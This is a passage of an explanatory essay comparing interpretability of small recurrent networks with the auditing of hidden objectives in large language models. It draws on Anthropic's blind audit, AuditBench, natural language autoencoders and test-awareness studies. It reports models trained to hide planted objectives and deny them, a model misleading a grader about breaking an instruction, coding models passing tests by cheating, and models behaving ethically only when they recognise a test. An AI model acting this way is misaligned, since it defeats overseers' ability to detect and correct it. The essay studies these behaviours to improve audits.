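He and colleagues find that most interpretability research concerns implementation, some concerns algorithms, and relatively little concerns the computational level. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) argues that critics of AI interpretability raise problems that cognitive neuroscientists have long faced.

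The levels help explain why success with small networks may not transfer to audits. Researchers who design a task specify the computational level themselves, then look for the algorithm and the parts that carry it out, whereas an auditor of objectives has to discover much of the computational level. Neuroscientists usually approach that level through behaviour, but as the corridor and CoinRun examples showed, the same behaviour can fit several objectives. He and colleagues' suggestion that findings at one level should constrain the others is more useful here. If a model's internals showed that it predicts a reward model's score and uses the prediction to choose its words, that would favour one explanation of its helpful behaviour over another.

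### How short can an explanation be?

Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, doubt that a large trained network can be usefully described in a way people could follow. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, but a player needs only three rules to never lose. Nobody has found a comparably short set of rules for Go, and a network that plays it well has to reflect the game's complexity. Networks that classify ordinary photographs also need to hold a lot of detail about the world. In 2019, researchers could not readily compress such networks below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and people could not make sense of even the compressed versions.

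On this view, the small recurrent networks are understandable because their tasks, like tic-tac-toe, are simple. A network trained on MemoryPro has tens of thousands of weights, but a few sentences about a ring of fixed points explain most of what it does. This is weak evidence about whether a similarly short explanation exists for a model that has learned facts about almost every subject.

But an audit only needs to describe the model's objective, which could be much simpler than the skills that serve it. The objective of a Go program could be "win the game", even if no short set of rules describes how it chooses its moves. Similarly, Anthropic's planted-objective model has one simple aim behind many unrelated behaviours. An objective could also be a messy collection of tendencies, in which case Lillicrap and Kording's doubt would apply to it too.

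They recommend that researchers focus on what people can already understand: a network's architecture, its learning rule and the loss it minimises. This may be good advice for building a better network, but an auditor needs more, because a network can learn to pursue something other than what its training code rewards, as the CoinRun agents seem to have done.

### Testing methods where the answer is known

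In their microprocessor study, Jonas and Kording recommend that researchers test their methods on artificial systems whose workings are known, and they offer the chip for this purpose. Others have taken up the idea. *The Landscape of Causal Discovery Data* (2024) lists the simulated chip among the datasets for testing causal methods, and *Predictive coding and stochastic resonance as fundamental principles of auditory perception* (2022) suggests using fully known systems to check methods in tinnitus research. The study therefore supports using small systems as tests, although critics of interpretability can easily cite it as a reason to give up on them. It also gives reason to doubt the results of an untested method on any system, large or small.

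Engineers designed the 6502, so its circuit diagram provides a known answer that does not depend on the methods under test. The test of JEDI on MemoryPro instead compared JEDI's results with fixed points that an earlier analysis had found. Agreement between the two is useful evidence, but both could miss the same thing. Benchmarks with deliberately built-in dynamics would avoid this problem.

Lindsay (2022) argues in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* that trained networks are better tests of neuroscience methods than the chip. Their units combine many weighted inputs, roughly as neurons do, so they are more likely to meet the assumptions of methods developed for brains. She also considers it an advantage that nobody knows in advance how a trained network works. Researchers who already know the answer may unknowingly steer an analysis towards it, then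 credit the method for finding it.

When the right answer isn't known, Lindsay would judge a method by whether its results lead to new experiments and whether those experiments come out as predicted. For example, if an analysis of a network that reads handwritten digits separates activity related to the digit from activity related to noise in the image, removing the noise-related activity should improve the network's accuracy. She also wants researchers to choose methods and networks beforehand and report every result, including failures.

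This is a good standard, but the Donkey Kong transistor shows that the prediction must also be one that would probably fail if the explanation were wrong. Known answers are still useful for finding out how often a method misleads people, and we can address Lindsay's worry about them by hiding the answer from whoever applies the method.

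## How are the goals of large language-model agents audited today?

In 2025, Anthropic tested four teams of auditors on the chocolate-adding model, whose objective the organisers knew but the auditors did not. The model had learned about reward models' errors from invented documents, and its hidden objective was to get high scores from a reward model.

After a period of open investigation, each team received one of the model's 52 odd behaviours. The team had to explain its cause and list the model's other behaviours that had the same cause. This meant finding the objective that connected the behaviours, not just cataloguing them. Three of the four teams succeeded.

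### How the teams found the objective

Some of the teams' methods only involved talking to the model. The teams asked it to rate its own character, and it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy. They also wrote the start of its answer as a private scratchpad, and its continuation sometimes revealed that it was avoiding any mention of reward models.

Other auditors used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few directions, or *features*, at a time. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts in which it is most active. The best-performing team gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and looked through the features it activated. One of these was most active on training documents about reward-model errors. This took one researcher 90 minutes. Once a team had found the documents, it could read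 the full list of errors or prompt the model for everything it had learned about them.

Anthropic later found that an ordinary search of the training data for text similar in meaning to the same sentence worked as well as the features, which had seemed to reveal something the model was hiding. The search did not use the model at all. The features had a clearer advantage when researchers started from a behaviour. A search with the chocolate omelette recipe found only more recipes, whereas features for reward-model errors were active while the model wrote the recipe.

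The team that failed was the only one without access to training data. Four teams are too few to show that this was why it failed, and Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance. Still, a real model's training data may not contain a small set of documents that explains what is wrong with the model, so auditors need methods that don't depend on finding one.

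### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

Audits by people are hard to repeat because anyone who has learned the answer can't take part again. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models and used another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to audit them. Each of the 56 is a version of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours are close to objectives, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty, while others are only habits, such as becoming much more peppy as a conversation goes on.

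Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways. Half the models learned from 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. The other half learned from 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the behaviour had appeared. The researchers then trained all the models not to confess, either by having them imitate conversations that gave nothing away or by a method called KTO, which also penalises examples of confession. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of discouraging confession produced 56 models. Before the training against confession, document-trained models confessed on about 51% of test prompts and conversation-trained models on about 9%. KTO reduced these rates to about 2% and 1%.

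The investigator could always talk to the model, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. It finished by making ten predictions, and a run counted as a success if another language model judged that any of them described the planted behaviour. This is a generous standard, because a report with one true accusation and nine false ones would leave a developer with a lot of work to do. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the investigator 16 times on every model with every tool, with results like these:

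| What the investigator had | Success (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Text completion, with a helper model | 58.0 |
| User sampling, with a helper model | 53.2 |
| Prefilling, with a helper model | 51.6 |
| Conversation only | 35.5 |
| The same three prompting tools, without a helper | 34.5–35.0 |
| Results from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9 |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3 |

*Prefilling* means writing the start of the model's answer. In *text completion*, the model continues raw text without the usual chat format. In *user sampling*, it writes the user's next message. The helper is another language model that writes many varied prompts for the tool and returns all the results.

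### Why prompting did best

Much of the top three tools' success comes from the helper. Without the helper, the investigator never used text completion in two-thirds of the runs where it was available. When the investigator could prefill the model's answers, it often started them with words the model would probably have chosen anyway.

Text completion also suits models trained on documents, because they continue text of the kind they learned from. With a helper, it succeeded on 86.6% of runs on document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, and on 82.6% of runs on those trained with KTO. Its overall success rate was 58.0%, which implies a rate of only about 31% on conversation-trained models, since the four groups of models are equal in size.

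User sampling, in which the model writes users' messages, can find behaviours that depend on who is asking. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. The investigator rarely found it through conversation, and no internal tool helped. But under user sampling the model produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, because its training had included such users. The investigator then compared how the model treated users from different AI companies, and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the conversation-trained one. Both models had received the weaker training against confession.

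The internal tools included sparse autoencoders and two kinds of *steering*, which adds a chosen direction to a model's activations. They also included the *logit lens*, which shows what word an intermediate layer would predict, and *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. On document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, these five tools raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the corresponding conversation-trained models, average success stayed at about 34%. On models with KTO training, the investigator did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse with an internal tool than with conversation alone.

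The reason for this pattern is uncertain. Documents describe the behaviour in words, so training on them may make the concept active even in unrelated conversations. Sparse autoencoders and oracles could then detect it, since the investigator's versions of these tools read activations from 50 generic prompts. A model trained only on examples of the behaviour may have no such description of it. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite evidence that narrow fine-tuning changes a small, interpretable part of a model's representations. If so, even the hardest of the 56 models to audit may be easier than one whose objective emerged gradually over its whole training.

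### Good evidence that the auditor doesn't use

An internal tool can reveal the right evidence without improving the audit. Sheshadri and colleagues also ran each tool without an investigator and checked whether its output pointed to the planted behaviour. In what they call the *tool-to-agent gap*, tools that did well on this test often made little difference to the investigator's success.

One cause is that steering a model towards honesty often made it admit to faults it didn't have, which wasted the investigator's time. When the investigator had summaries from Petri, it questioned the model about a third as often as usual and missed behaviours it would normally have found.

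It's also easier to check a hypothesis than to think of one. One of the 56 models cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passes the given tests. The sparse autoencoder showed directly relevant features, for the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator then asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and never tested for the cheating.

Sometimes a tool supplies the missing hypothesis. Using conversation alone, the investigator identified a document-trained model's scepticism of AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, which showed features related to AI governance and regulation, the investigator succeeded in 8 of 16. The investigator succeeded in 14 runs with activation oracles, but in 15 with text completion and a helper.

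### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Developers usually have earlier versions of a model, so an auditor can look for what changed. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tests two ways of doing this on AuditBench. One works on the weights. If W is a table of weights before fine-tuning and W′ the same table afterwards, the change can be written as a sum of simple patterns, ordered by size:

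W′ − W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each pattern reads one direction (v) in the layer's input and writes one direction (u) in its output, with strength σ. The method keeps only the strongest pattern. For example, a change with rows (4.1, 1.8) and (1.8, 1.4) has two patterns, with strengths 5 and 0.5. The stronger one alone has rows (4, 2) and (2, 1). If training concentrated the planted behaviour in the strongest pattern, most of what the method discards is unrelated to that behaviour.

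The other method, *adversarial decoding*, uses only the scores that a model gives to possible next words. It exaggerates the differences between the fine-tuned model and a reference model. For example, if the fine-tuned model scores two words at 5 and 2, it will nearly always produce the first. If the reference model scores them at 5 and −1, fine-tuning has raised the second word's score by 3. Adding twice each word's gain to its fine-tuned score gives 5 and 8, so the second word becomes the more likely one. When the base model isn't available, a model with a safety prompt can serve as the reference.

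Keeping the strongest pattern of weight changes worked much better than earlier methods on document-trained models, but stayed near the baseline on conversation-trained ones. Adversarial decoding matched this performance. Internal tools had also helped most on document-trained models, so these results may reflect how the behaviours were planted more than the general strength of either method. A useful control for any such comparison is to run it on two identical models and check that it finds no differences.

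### From activations to sentences

A sparse autoencoder leaves the auditor with a list of features to interpret. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the list with ordinary English. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, uses three copies of the audited model:

1. The target model reads some text. The researchers take its activation h at one layer and one *token*, which is a word or part of a word.
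2. The verbaliser receives h in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes an explanation, usually four or five short passages.
3. The reconstructor, a copy that stops at the layer h came from, reads only the explanation and produces an estimate ĥ of the original activation.
4. Training reduces the average squared error, |h − ĥ|².

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression and the verbaliser by reinforcement learning. If h were the single number 5, and the reconstructor turned one explanation into 4.5 and another into 3, their squared errors would be 0.25 and 4. Reinforcement learning would then make the verbaliser more likely to produce explanations like the first.

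Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance of h from its mean)

Always guessing the mean scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Their NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require explanations to be readable or true. In early experiments, some runs degenerated into garbled text even as reconstruction kept improving. The researchers therefore first train both copies on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5, which they asked to imagine what a language model would be "thinking" at the end of each passage. A penalty then discourages the verbaliser from drifting too far from its starting point. This keeps the explanations in fluent English, but they start from another model's guesses.

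Paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly. This is some evidence that the information is in their ordinary meaning rather than in a private code shared by the two copies.

### The hidden objective again, without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried NLAs on the same hidden-objective model, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. In earlier automated audits of this model, sparse autoencoders had helped only if their own training data included the invented documents about reward-model errors. For their audit, the team trained the new NLA and sparse autoencoder on generic text without those documents.

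Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced the method, reports that auditors without access to the model's training data found the hidden motivation in 12% to 15% of attempts when they had a natural language autoencoder (NLA), and in less than 3% when they didn't, even with other interpretability tools. The human team had failed without access to the training data, so this is real progress, although more than five in six attempts with an NLA still failed.

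In a typical success, the auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA on its answer and found explanations that mentioned known reward-model biases. Such successes call for caution because the researchers trained this NLA at a layer where earlier work had already located a feature for reward-model bias. Explanations from NLAs at a later layer mentioned particular biases but not reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which layer to choose.

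The verbaliser also began as a copy of the audited model, so it had the invented documents in its own weights. When given a related activation, it might have reproduced their content from its weights instead of reading it from the activation. A true lead may be useful to an auditor either way, but this possibility weakens the claim that the activation contained the idea.

An audit counted as a success if it showed that the model knew its behaviours were documented reward-model errors, but the model had this knowledge before it had the objective. The link to chocolate in the recipe strengthens the case, but a separate causal test would still be needed to show that the knowledge drove the behaviour.

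NLAs helped auditors who could search all the training data. But auditors who could search only the pre-training data found the invented documents almost immediately, and an NLA was almost a distraction for them.

### Are the explanations true?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims about the text were common in NLA explanations and did not become much rarer with training. For example, one explanation of a couplet about a rabbit quoted a line about a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were more likely to be true. These findings cover only claims about the text, because nobody can directly check claims about the model's reasoning in the same way.

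Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that accurate reconstruction would not establish such a claim either. An explanation can contain enough information to identify an activation and still misdescribe what the activation does.

A reconstructor could rebuild a network's state without error from an explanation that is wrong about what the state holds. On MemoryAnti trials, for example, if the stimulus is at 40 degrees, the network stores the response, 220 degrees. The explanation "the stimulus was at 40 degrees" still identifies this state perfectly, because every stimulus has exactly one response. A causal test can distinguish a stored stimulus from a stored response only if the two explanations predict different results. Moving the stored angle by 10 degrees would not distinguish them, because the report would move by 10 degrees either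 way. Changing the rule to MemoryPro during the delay would be more informative, because the network should then report 40 degrees if it stored the stimulus and 220 degrees if it stored the response.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did run causal tests. They edited an explanation, passed the old and new versions through the reconstructor, and used the difference Δ between the results to change the model's activation:

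h′ = h + α |h| Δ / |Δ|

where α sets the strength. In the test most relevant to objectives, a system prompt said that even numbers earned a reward, while the user asked for an odd number. Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one and didn't mention the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and applied the resulting edit, the model gave odd numbers much more often than after a random edit.

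This is good evidence that the activation was connected to the choice. Šekrst and Geld point out that it doesn't show the activation was a belief about reward, because a representation of the task instructions might have responded the same way. The behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

### Predicting what a model would do

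Knowing a model's learned objective should help predict what it will do when its situation changes. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) tested whether tools that read activations help with such predictions. Each test concerned a claim that some feature of a prompt caused a behaviour, which researchers could check by editing the prompt. None of the three tools improved on predictions from the transcript alone. Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better prompts and settings for each tool, but this made no difference.

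The feature and the behaviour usually both appeared in the tool outputs, but rarely with a stated connection between them. Of the claims where the edit changed the behaviour, only 0.6% had the causal link stated explicitly in NLA outputs. The same kinds of tools had clearly helped in audits of models with narrowly planted behaviours, so success on these model organisms may overstate the tools' usefulness on ordinary models.

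Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a similar limit with Qwen3-8B, a small open model. They showed it 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answer marked, then one with a wrong answer marked. If the model got the last question wrong, they removed the mark to see whether its answer changed, and tested whether natural language autoencoder (NLA) explanations could reveal that the mark had caused the error. The explanations got better at this during the first 100 steps of training and then stopped improving, and their changes to the method didn't help. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that activations may contain little information about what a model would have done otherwise.

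In other tests, longer training improved reconstruction, the training score, but made the explanations less useful, which supports Šekrst and Geld's argument. For example, the explanations became worse at revealing the historical period of a book. Bazzani and Mossing made claims about the text more accurate by briefly rewarding true ones and penalising false ones, but when they applied this reward throughout training, the explanations became vague and heavily hedged.

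### Audits before release

Anthropic uses NLAs in its audits of new models, mainly to generate hypotheses. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. NLA explanations suggested that the model had become fixated on the user's supposed first language well before it answered. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to look for faulty training data, and they found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the answer had not. These examples are much stronger evidence than the NLA explanations.

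Other cases are closer to the question of objectives. A Claude Mythos Preview model in training used a macro after being told not to, then added a variable to its code to indicate that it had not. NLA explanations described this as a way to mislead a grader. Bazzani and Mossing report that researchers also used NLAs during the training of Claude Opus 4.8 to find cases where the model seemed to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its answer mentioned. A model that often does this might have a high score as its objective instead of the user's task, as in the hidden-objective model. A few such transcripts are a reason to investigate, but they don't establish a lasting objective.

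Auditors also need to know whether a model recognises their tests. Anthropic found signs of such recognition in NLA explanations on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. The measure changed as expected when researchers made prompts more realistic or steered the model towards or away from awareness of a test. But it is not a calibrated estimate, and on one blackmail test the explanations showed less awareness than the model openly expressed.

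The computation that NLAs require limits how much of a model's work auditors can read. An NLA generates about 500 tokens to explain each activation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Agents' transcripts are often much longer. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) examined 4.7 million explanations from tests of concealment and of planted instructions. On three of four datasets, explaining 5% of positions was nearly as likely to produce an explanation that described the threat as explaining all of them. Chat structure was usually a better guide to choosing positions than signals from the model's computation.

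Much of the auditing that developers do is still behavioural. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI ran alignment evaluations on each other's public models to look for tendencies towards harmful actions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed and that appeared when staff inside the company used a model trained for long tasks. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from these failures. The evaluations should help catch the same failures again, but they did not exist until after the behaviour had been discovered.

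### What audits share with small-network research

Auditors of language models use several of the same methods as researchers who study small recurrent networks. Both groups train linear probes and edit activations to see whether behaviour changes. Editing activations to make a Sokoban network push a box in another direction is the same kind of experiment as editing them to make Claude Opus 4.6 choose an odd number. Auditors didn't necessarily borrow these methods from work on recurrent networks, since researchers also developed them directly on language models.

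Fixed-point analysis is not among the methods described in these audits. None of AuditBench's 13 tool configurations searches for fixed points or otherwise analyses a model's dynamics, and neither do the tactics Anthropic lists from its blind audit. NLAs fill only part of this gap. They describe an activation at one point in the text, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that NLAs cannot reveal the geometry of a model's representations or the algorithms it carries out. Researchers try to find both in small networks.

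On AuditBench, the investigator failed more often because it never saw the behaviour, followed a false lead, or didn't form the right hypothesis from good evidence than because it lacked an account of the model's algorithm. To improve these audits, a method from small-network research would have to help with one of those three problems, preferably on the conversation-trained models with KTO training, where no tool beat plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points.

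## What do small networks and designed tasks leave out?

A method that works on a 256-unit network may not help an auditor, because the small network may lack whatever makes a large agent hard to audit. The difference in size may matter less than the simplicity of the small network's tasks, how the large agent stores information, or its training on human writing.

### Simple tasks produce simple activity

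Neuroscientists who record hundreds of neurons usually find that a few patterns of activity account for most of the variation. *On simplicity and complexity in the brave new world of large-scale neuroscience* (Gao and Ganguli, 2015) collects many such results, including one in which 12 patterns captured a large share of the variation in 993 recorded units. Gao and Ganguli think the simplicity of the animals' tasks is a likelier explanation for these results than simple computation in the brain.

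The number of patterns needed is the *dimensionality* of the activity. Their argument that the task limits it goes like this:

1. Only a few quantities vary in a laboratory task, such as the direction of a reach and the time since it began.
2. Activity changes smoothly with these quantities, so two similar directions produce similar patterns.
3. Each quantity therefore has room for only so many clearly different patterns, roughly its range divided by the distance over which activity stays similar.
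4. Multiplying these numbers together gives the *neuronal task complexity*, which is an upper limit on the dimensionality.

In MemoryPro, the network must remember an angle between 0 and 360 degrees during a delay of up to 1,600 milliseconds. If its activity stays similar over about 60 degrees of angle and 200 milliseconds of time, the activity during the delay is limited to roughly (360/60) × (1,600/200) = 48 dimensions. This limit would be the same for a network of 256 units as for one of 256,000. If the network had to remember a second, independent angle, the limit would rise to 288.

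Driscoll and colleagues found a ring of fixed points in MemoryPro, but this is weak evidence that networks in general store things simply, because a task with only one angle to remember leaves little room for anything more complicated. A large agent fixing a bug deals with many quantities that vary independently, so its activity could be far more complex.

Gao and Ganguli recommend making the tasks harder, and networks trained on fifty tasks or on Sokoban are steps in that direction. The same limit would apply to an agent of any size if an auditor gave it a simple task and its activity varied smoothly with the few things that changed.

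An objective is harder to find if the agent has it on every trial. Dimensionality measures what varies between trials, but an unchanging objective adds a constant to the activity, and the analysis removes that constant when it subtracts the average. The auditor would need a task in which the objective's effect varies between trials, or another model with a different objective for comparison.

The number of dimensions also depends on how one counts. An article in The Transmitter compares neural activity to a printed page folded into a paper crane. The crane takes up three dimensions, but a reader has to unfold it into two to see the text. Similarly, a single number, the angle, specifies a position on a ring, but a researcher who uses a linear method will count at least two dimensions.

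### Size

There is some direct evidence that interpretability methods can fail as models grow. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes how researchers extracted interpretable features, including one that seemed to represent God, from an artificially simple model with 512 neurons. Strategies that worked on such simple models then failed on real language models. Different teams got different features from the same model, and a feature labelled "God" might respond to any vaguely religious text, or to text with no apparent connection to religion.

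The best reply is that a very simple model did predict something about large ones. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* describes work by Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore on a toy model, originally from Anthropic, that has to store more concepts than it has dimensions. When the model stored all the concepts as overlapping directions, its error was inversely proportional to its width, so doubling the width should halve the error.

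They then examined open language models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The overlaps between the models' vectors for different tokens shrank in proportion to 1/m, where m is the model's width, as predicted. The error fell in proportion to 1/m^0.91, so doubling the width multiplied it by about 0.53. The agreement is impressive over such a large range of sizes, but it concerns the vectors in the models' output layers and how well the models predict text, so it can't be used to infer what any of them is trying to achieve.

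Gao and Ganguli also give a reason to think that size alone is not the obstacle. Suppose activity varies in K dimensions, and a researcher records M units in P different situations. They find that the researcher can recover the structure if M and P are both larger than K and

SNR × √(M P) > K

where SNR is the strength of the signal relative to the noise. With K = 20 and an SNR of 0.1, recording somewhat more than 200 units in 200 situations would be enough. The total number of units does not appear in the formula, provided it is much larger than M. The result assumes that the patterns lie near a flat subspace, which may not be true of a language model. But if something like it holds, an auditor should worry less about how many neurons a model has than about how many different things its activity depends on.

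### A memory that grows with the text

A small recurrent network keeps all its memory in a hidden state of fixed size, while a transformer stores new vectors for every token it processes. If a transformer has 50 layers and each layer stores two vectors of 1,000 numbers per token, it adds 100,000 numbers with each token and holds a billion after 10,000 tokens. A search for fixed points needs a state that can stay the same from one step to the next, but the transformer's store grows with every token.

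The model retrieves information from the store by attention. For each earlier token i, it calculates a score s(i) for how relevant that token is to the current one, then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

weight(i) = exp(s(i)) / Σ exp(s(j))

If one relevant token scores 4 and one irrelevant token scores 0, the relevant token gets 98% of the weight. With 100 irrelevant tokens that all score 0, it gets only 35%, although its score hasn't changed. An explanation tested only on short prompts could therefore fail on an agent's long transcript.

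The context can also change what a model can do. In Patel's interview *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken*, Douglas, who worked on Google's Gemini models, describes an evaluation in which a model learned an obscure language from material in its context better than a human expert could over a couple of months. The model's weights did not change. An auditor who examines the weights and a few short prompts might not learn much about how an agent behaves after reading a million tokens.

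This kind of memory is easier to read, though, than a hidden state, for which researchers usually need probes or similar tools. If an agent has written "the tests must pass" in its notes, the auditor can read the note, delete it and run the agent again.

This only works for information that the agent puts into words. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and cites an OpenAI finding that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If this trend continues, auditors will depend more on the activations and get less help from the readable text.

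### Aims learned from human writing

The MemoryAnti network was trained on a task that involves only stimuli, rules and directions. A language model is trained on a vast number of descriptions of people and their motives, and any objective it develops may be built from the concepts in those descriptions.

OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) describes training GPT-4o to give incorrect advice about car maintenance. When a user then asked for ways to make money quickly, the model's first suggestions were robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Other researchers had seen similar effects after training models to write insecure code.

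To find out why, OpenAI used sparse autoencoders to look for features that had become more active. One seemed to represent a "misaligned persona", which the model had learned from text describing bad behaviour. The model misbehaved more when steered towards this feature and less when steered away from it, which is good evidence that the feature helps cause the misbehaviour. Further training on correct information also made the model behave better.

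Someone who had seen damage to a shared part affect several tasks in Driscoll's networks might reasonably have guessed that retraining a shared part in a language model would also change its behaviour elsewhere. But nobody could have learned from a small network that advice about cars and advice about money share a part. They presumably share it because, in human writing, a person who gives malicious advice about one thing tends to give it about others.

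For an auditor, knowing what a signal represents matters more than knowing that it affects many behaviours. The signal might represent carelessness, spite or a wish to please, and a network that has never learned these concepts can't help the auditor tell them apart.

### Recognising a test

Unlike small networks, large models can sometimes recognise that they are being studied, which can spoil an audit. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the measured rate of misalignment unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action to pass them.

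Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations that represented this awareness and subtracted it. The model then misbehaved roughly 8% of the time. Nanda and colleagues note that the direction might also have contained concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could have caused some of the misbehaviour instead of revealing it. They don't think this happened, but they consider it important to check.

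Small networks might be useful for studying this flaw. A researcher could give the corridor agent an input that is 1 when an inspector is present and 0 otherwise, and train it to go to the light when the input is 1 and to the right-hand end when it is 0. The researcher could then subtract the network's internal signal for the inspector and check whether the agent behaves as it does when the inspector is absent. Because the researcher already knows the right answer, they would find out when subtraction reveals the usual behaviour and when it produces something new.

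However, this experiment would leave out the hardest part, which is inferring from many small clues that one is in a test. A language model has to do this, whereas the network gets its warning from a single labelled input. Sonnet 4.5, for instance, could detect that another language model had written the text. The monkeys that had to work out their task from rewards are a little closer, but they weren't trying to satisfy an observer either.

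### When a simplification is harmless

The general answer to all these objections is that experiments are supposed to leave things out. If two situations differ in many ways, nobody can tell which difference caused the result. Langosco and colleagues learned something about their agents by moving the coin and keeping the rest of the game the same. They could not have made such a clean comparison with an ordinary agent working on the open internet.

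A simplification fails if it removes the thing under study. A tube with the air removed is useful for showing that a feather and a coin fall at the same rate, but useless for studying parachutes, which need air to work. Similarly, researchers can study how a context signal selects a computation in a network trained only on angles. They can't use that network to study how an agent conceals its aims, because it has no aims and no one to conceal them from.

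Neuroscientists have had a similar argument about animals. According to Neuroscience News, Xaq Pitkow and Dora Angelaki argue that simple laboratory tasks are badly suited to exposing the brain's distinctive ability, which is to make good guesses from uncertain evidence. They want tasks closer to real conditions.

Researchers can't always tell in advance which omissions matter. The line attractor in Mante's network, for example, depended on training with noise and weak evidence, which someone might have left out as nuisances. Researchers can test whether an omission matters by putting the missing element back, as long as they know what it is and can fit it into a small network. This is easy with noise but not with a lifetime's worth of human writing.

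Gao and Ganguli recommend studying artificial networks because researchers can run almost any experiment on them, but they don't expect the results to explain directly how brains work. They hope people will learn what it means to understand a complicated circuit, and which experiments and analyses lead to that understanding. They borrow a test from the physicist Richard Feynman, who thought that we understand an equation when we can say something about its solutions without solving it. By this test, being able to simulate a network completely doesn't mean we understand it.

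### Did early models mislead the field?

Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, disputes our assumption that small models are at least easier to read than large ones. In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that early models gave researchers a false picture of how networks arrange concepts, and that neurons in large modern models are easier to understand.

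The dispute is about *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. A common explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting their directions overlap. For example, two neurons can hold three features along the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). If only the second feature is present, a reading along the first direction gives −0.5 instead of 0. The network can tolerate such errors if the features rarely occur together, but anyone who examines one neuron at a time will find that it responds to a mix of features.

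Neurons can also respond to several features without superposition, as *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* points out. If two neurons represent two features along (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), the features do not interfere, yet each neuron responds to both. Driscoll's tanh networks had this kind of structure.

Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image model, that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata thinks it detects V shapes, though researchers had long taken it as proof that networks mix concepts arbitrarily. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes reduce its activation.

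He calls the general pattern *recursive generalisation*, in which a neuron starts with one concept and adds related ones. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the essay at length, gives the example of a neuron that detected the letters "iy", then "diy", then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last stages would think the neuron was responding to two unrelated things.

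Much of the attention went to the essay's figures. In 2023, Cammarata worked on an OpenAI project that used GPT-4 to explain the neurons of an older model. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 neurons had explanations that correlated well with their activity, but the vast majority did not. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* gives the share of neurons interpreted then and a new estimate for the same model. The figures for Qwen3-32B, a newer and larger open model, come from what Cammarata calls a preliminary audit.

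| Model and year of audit | What the auditors counted | Share (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neurons they could interpret, out of 307,200 | 1.7 |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | About 70 |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles with one main job | About 90 |
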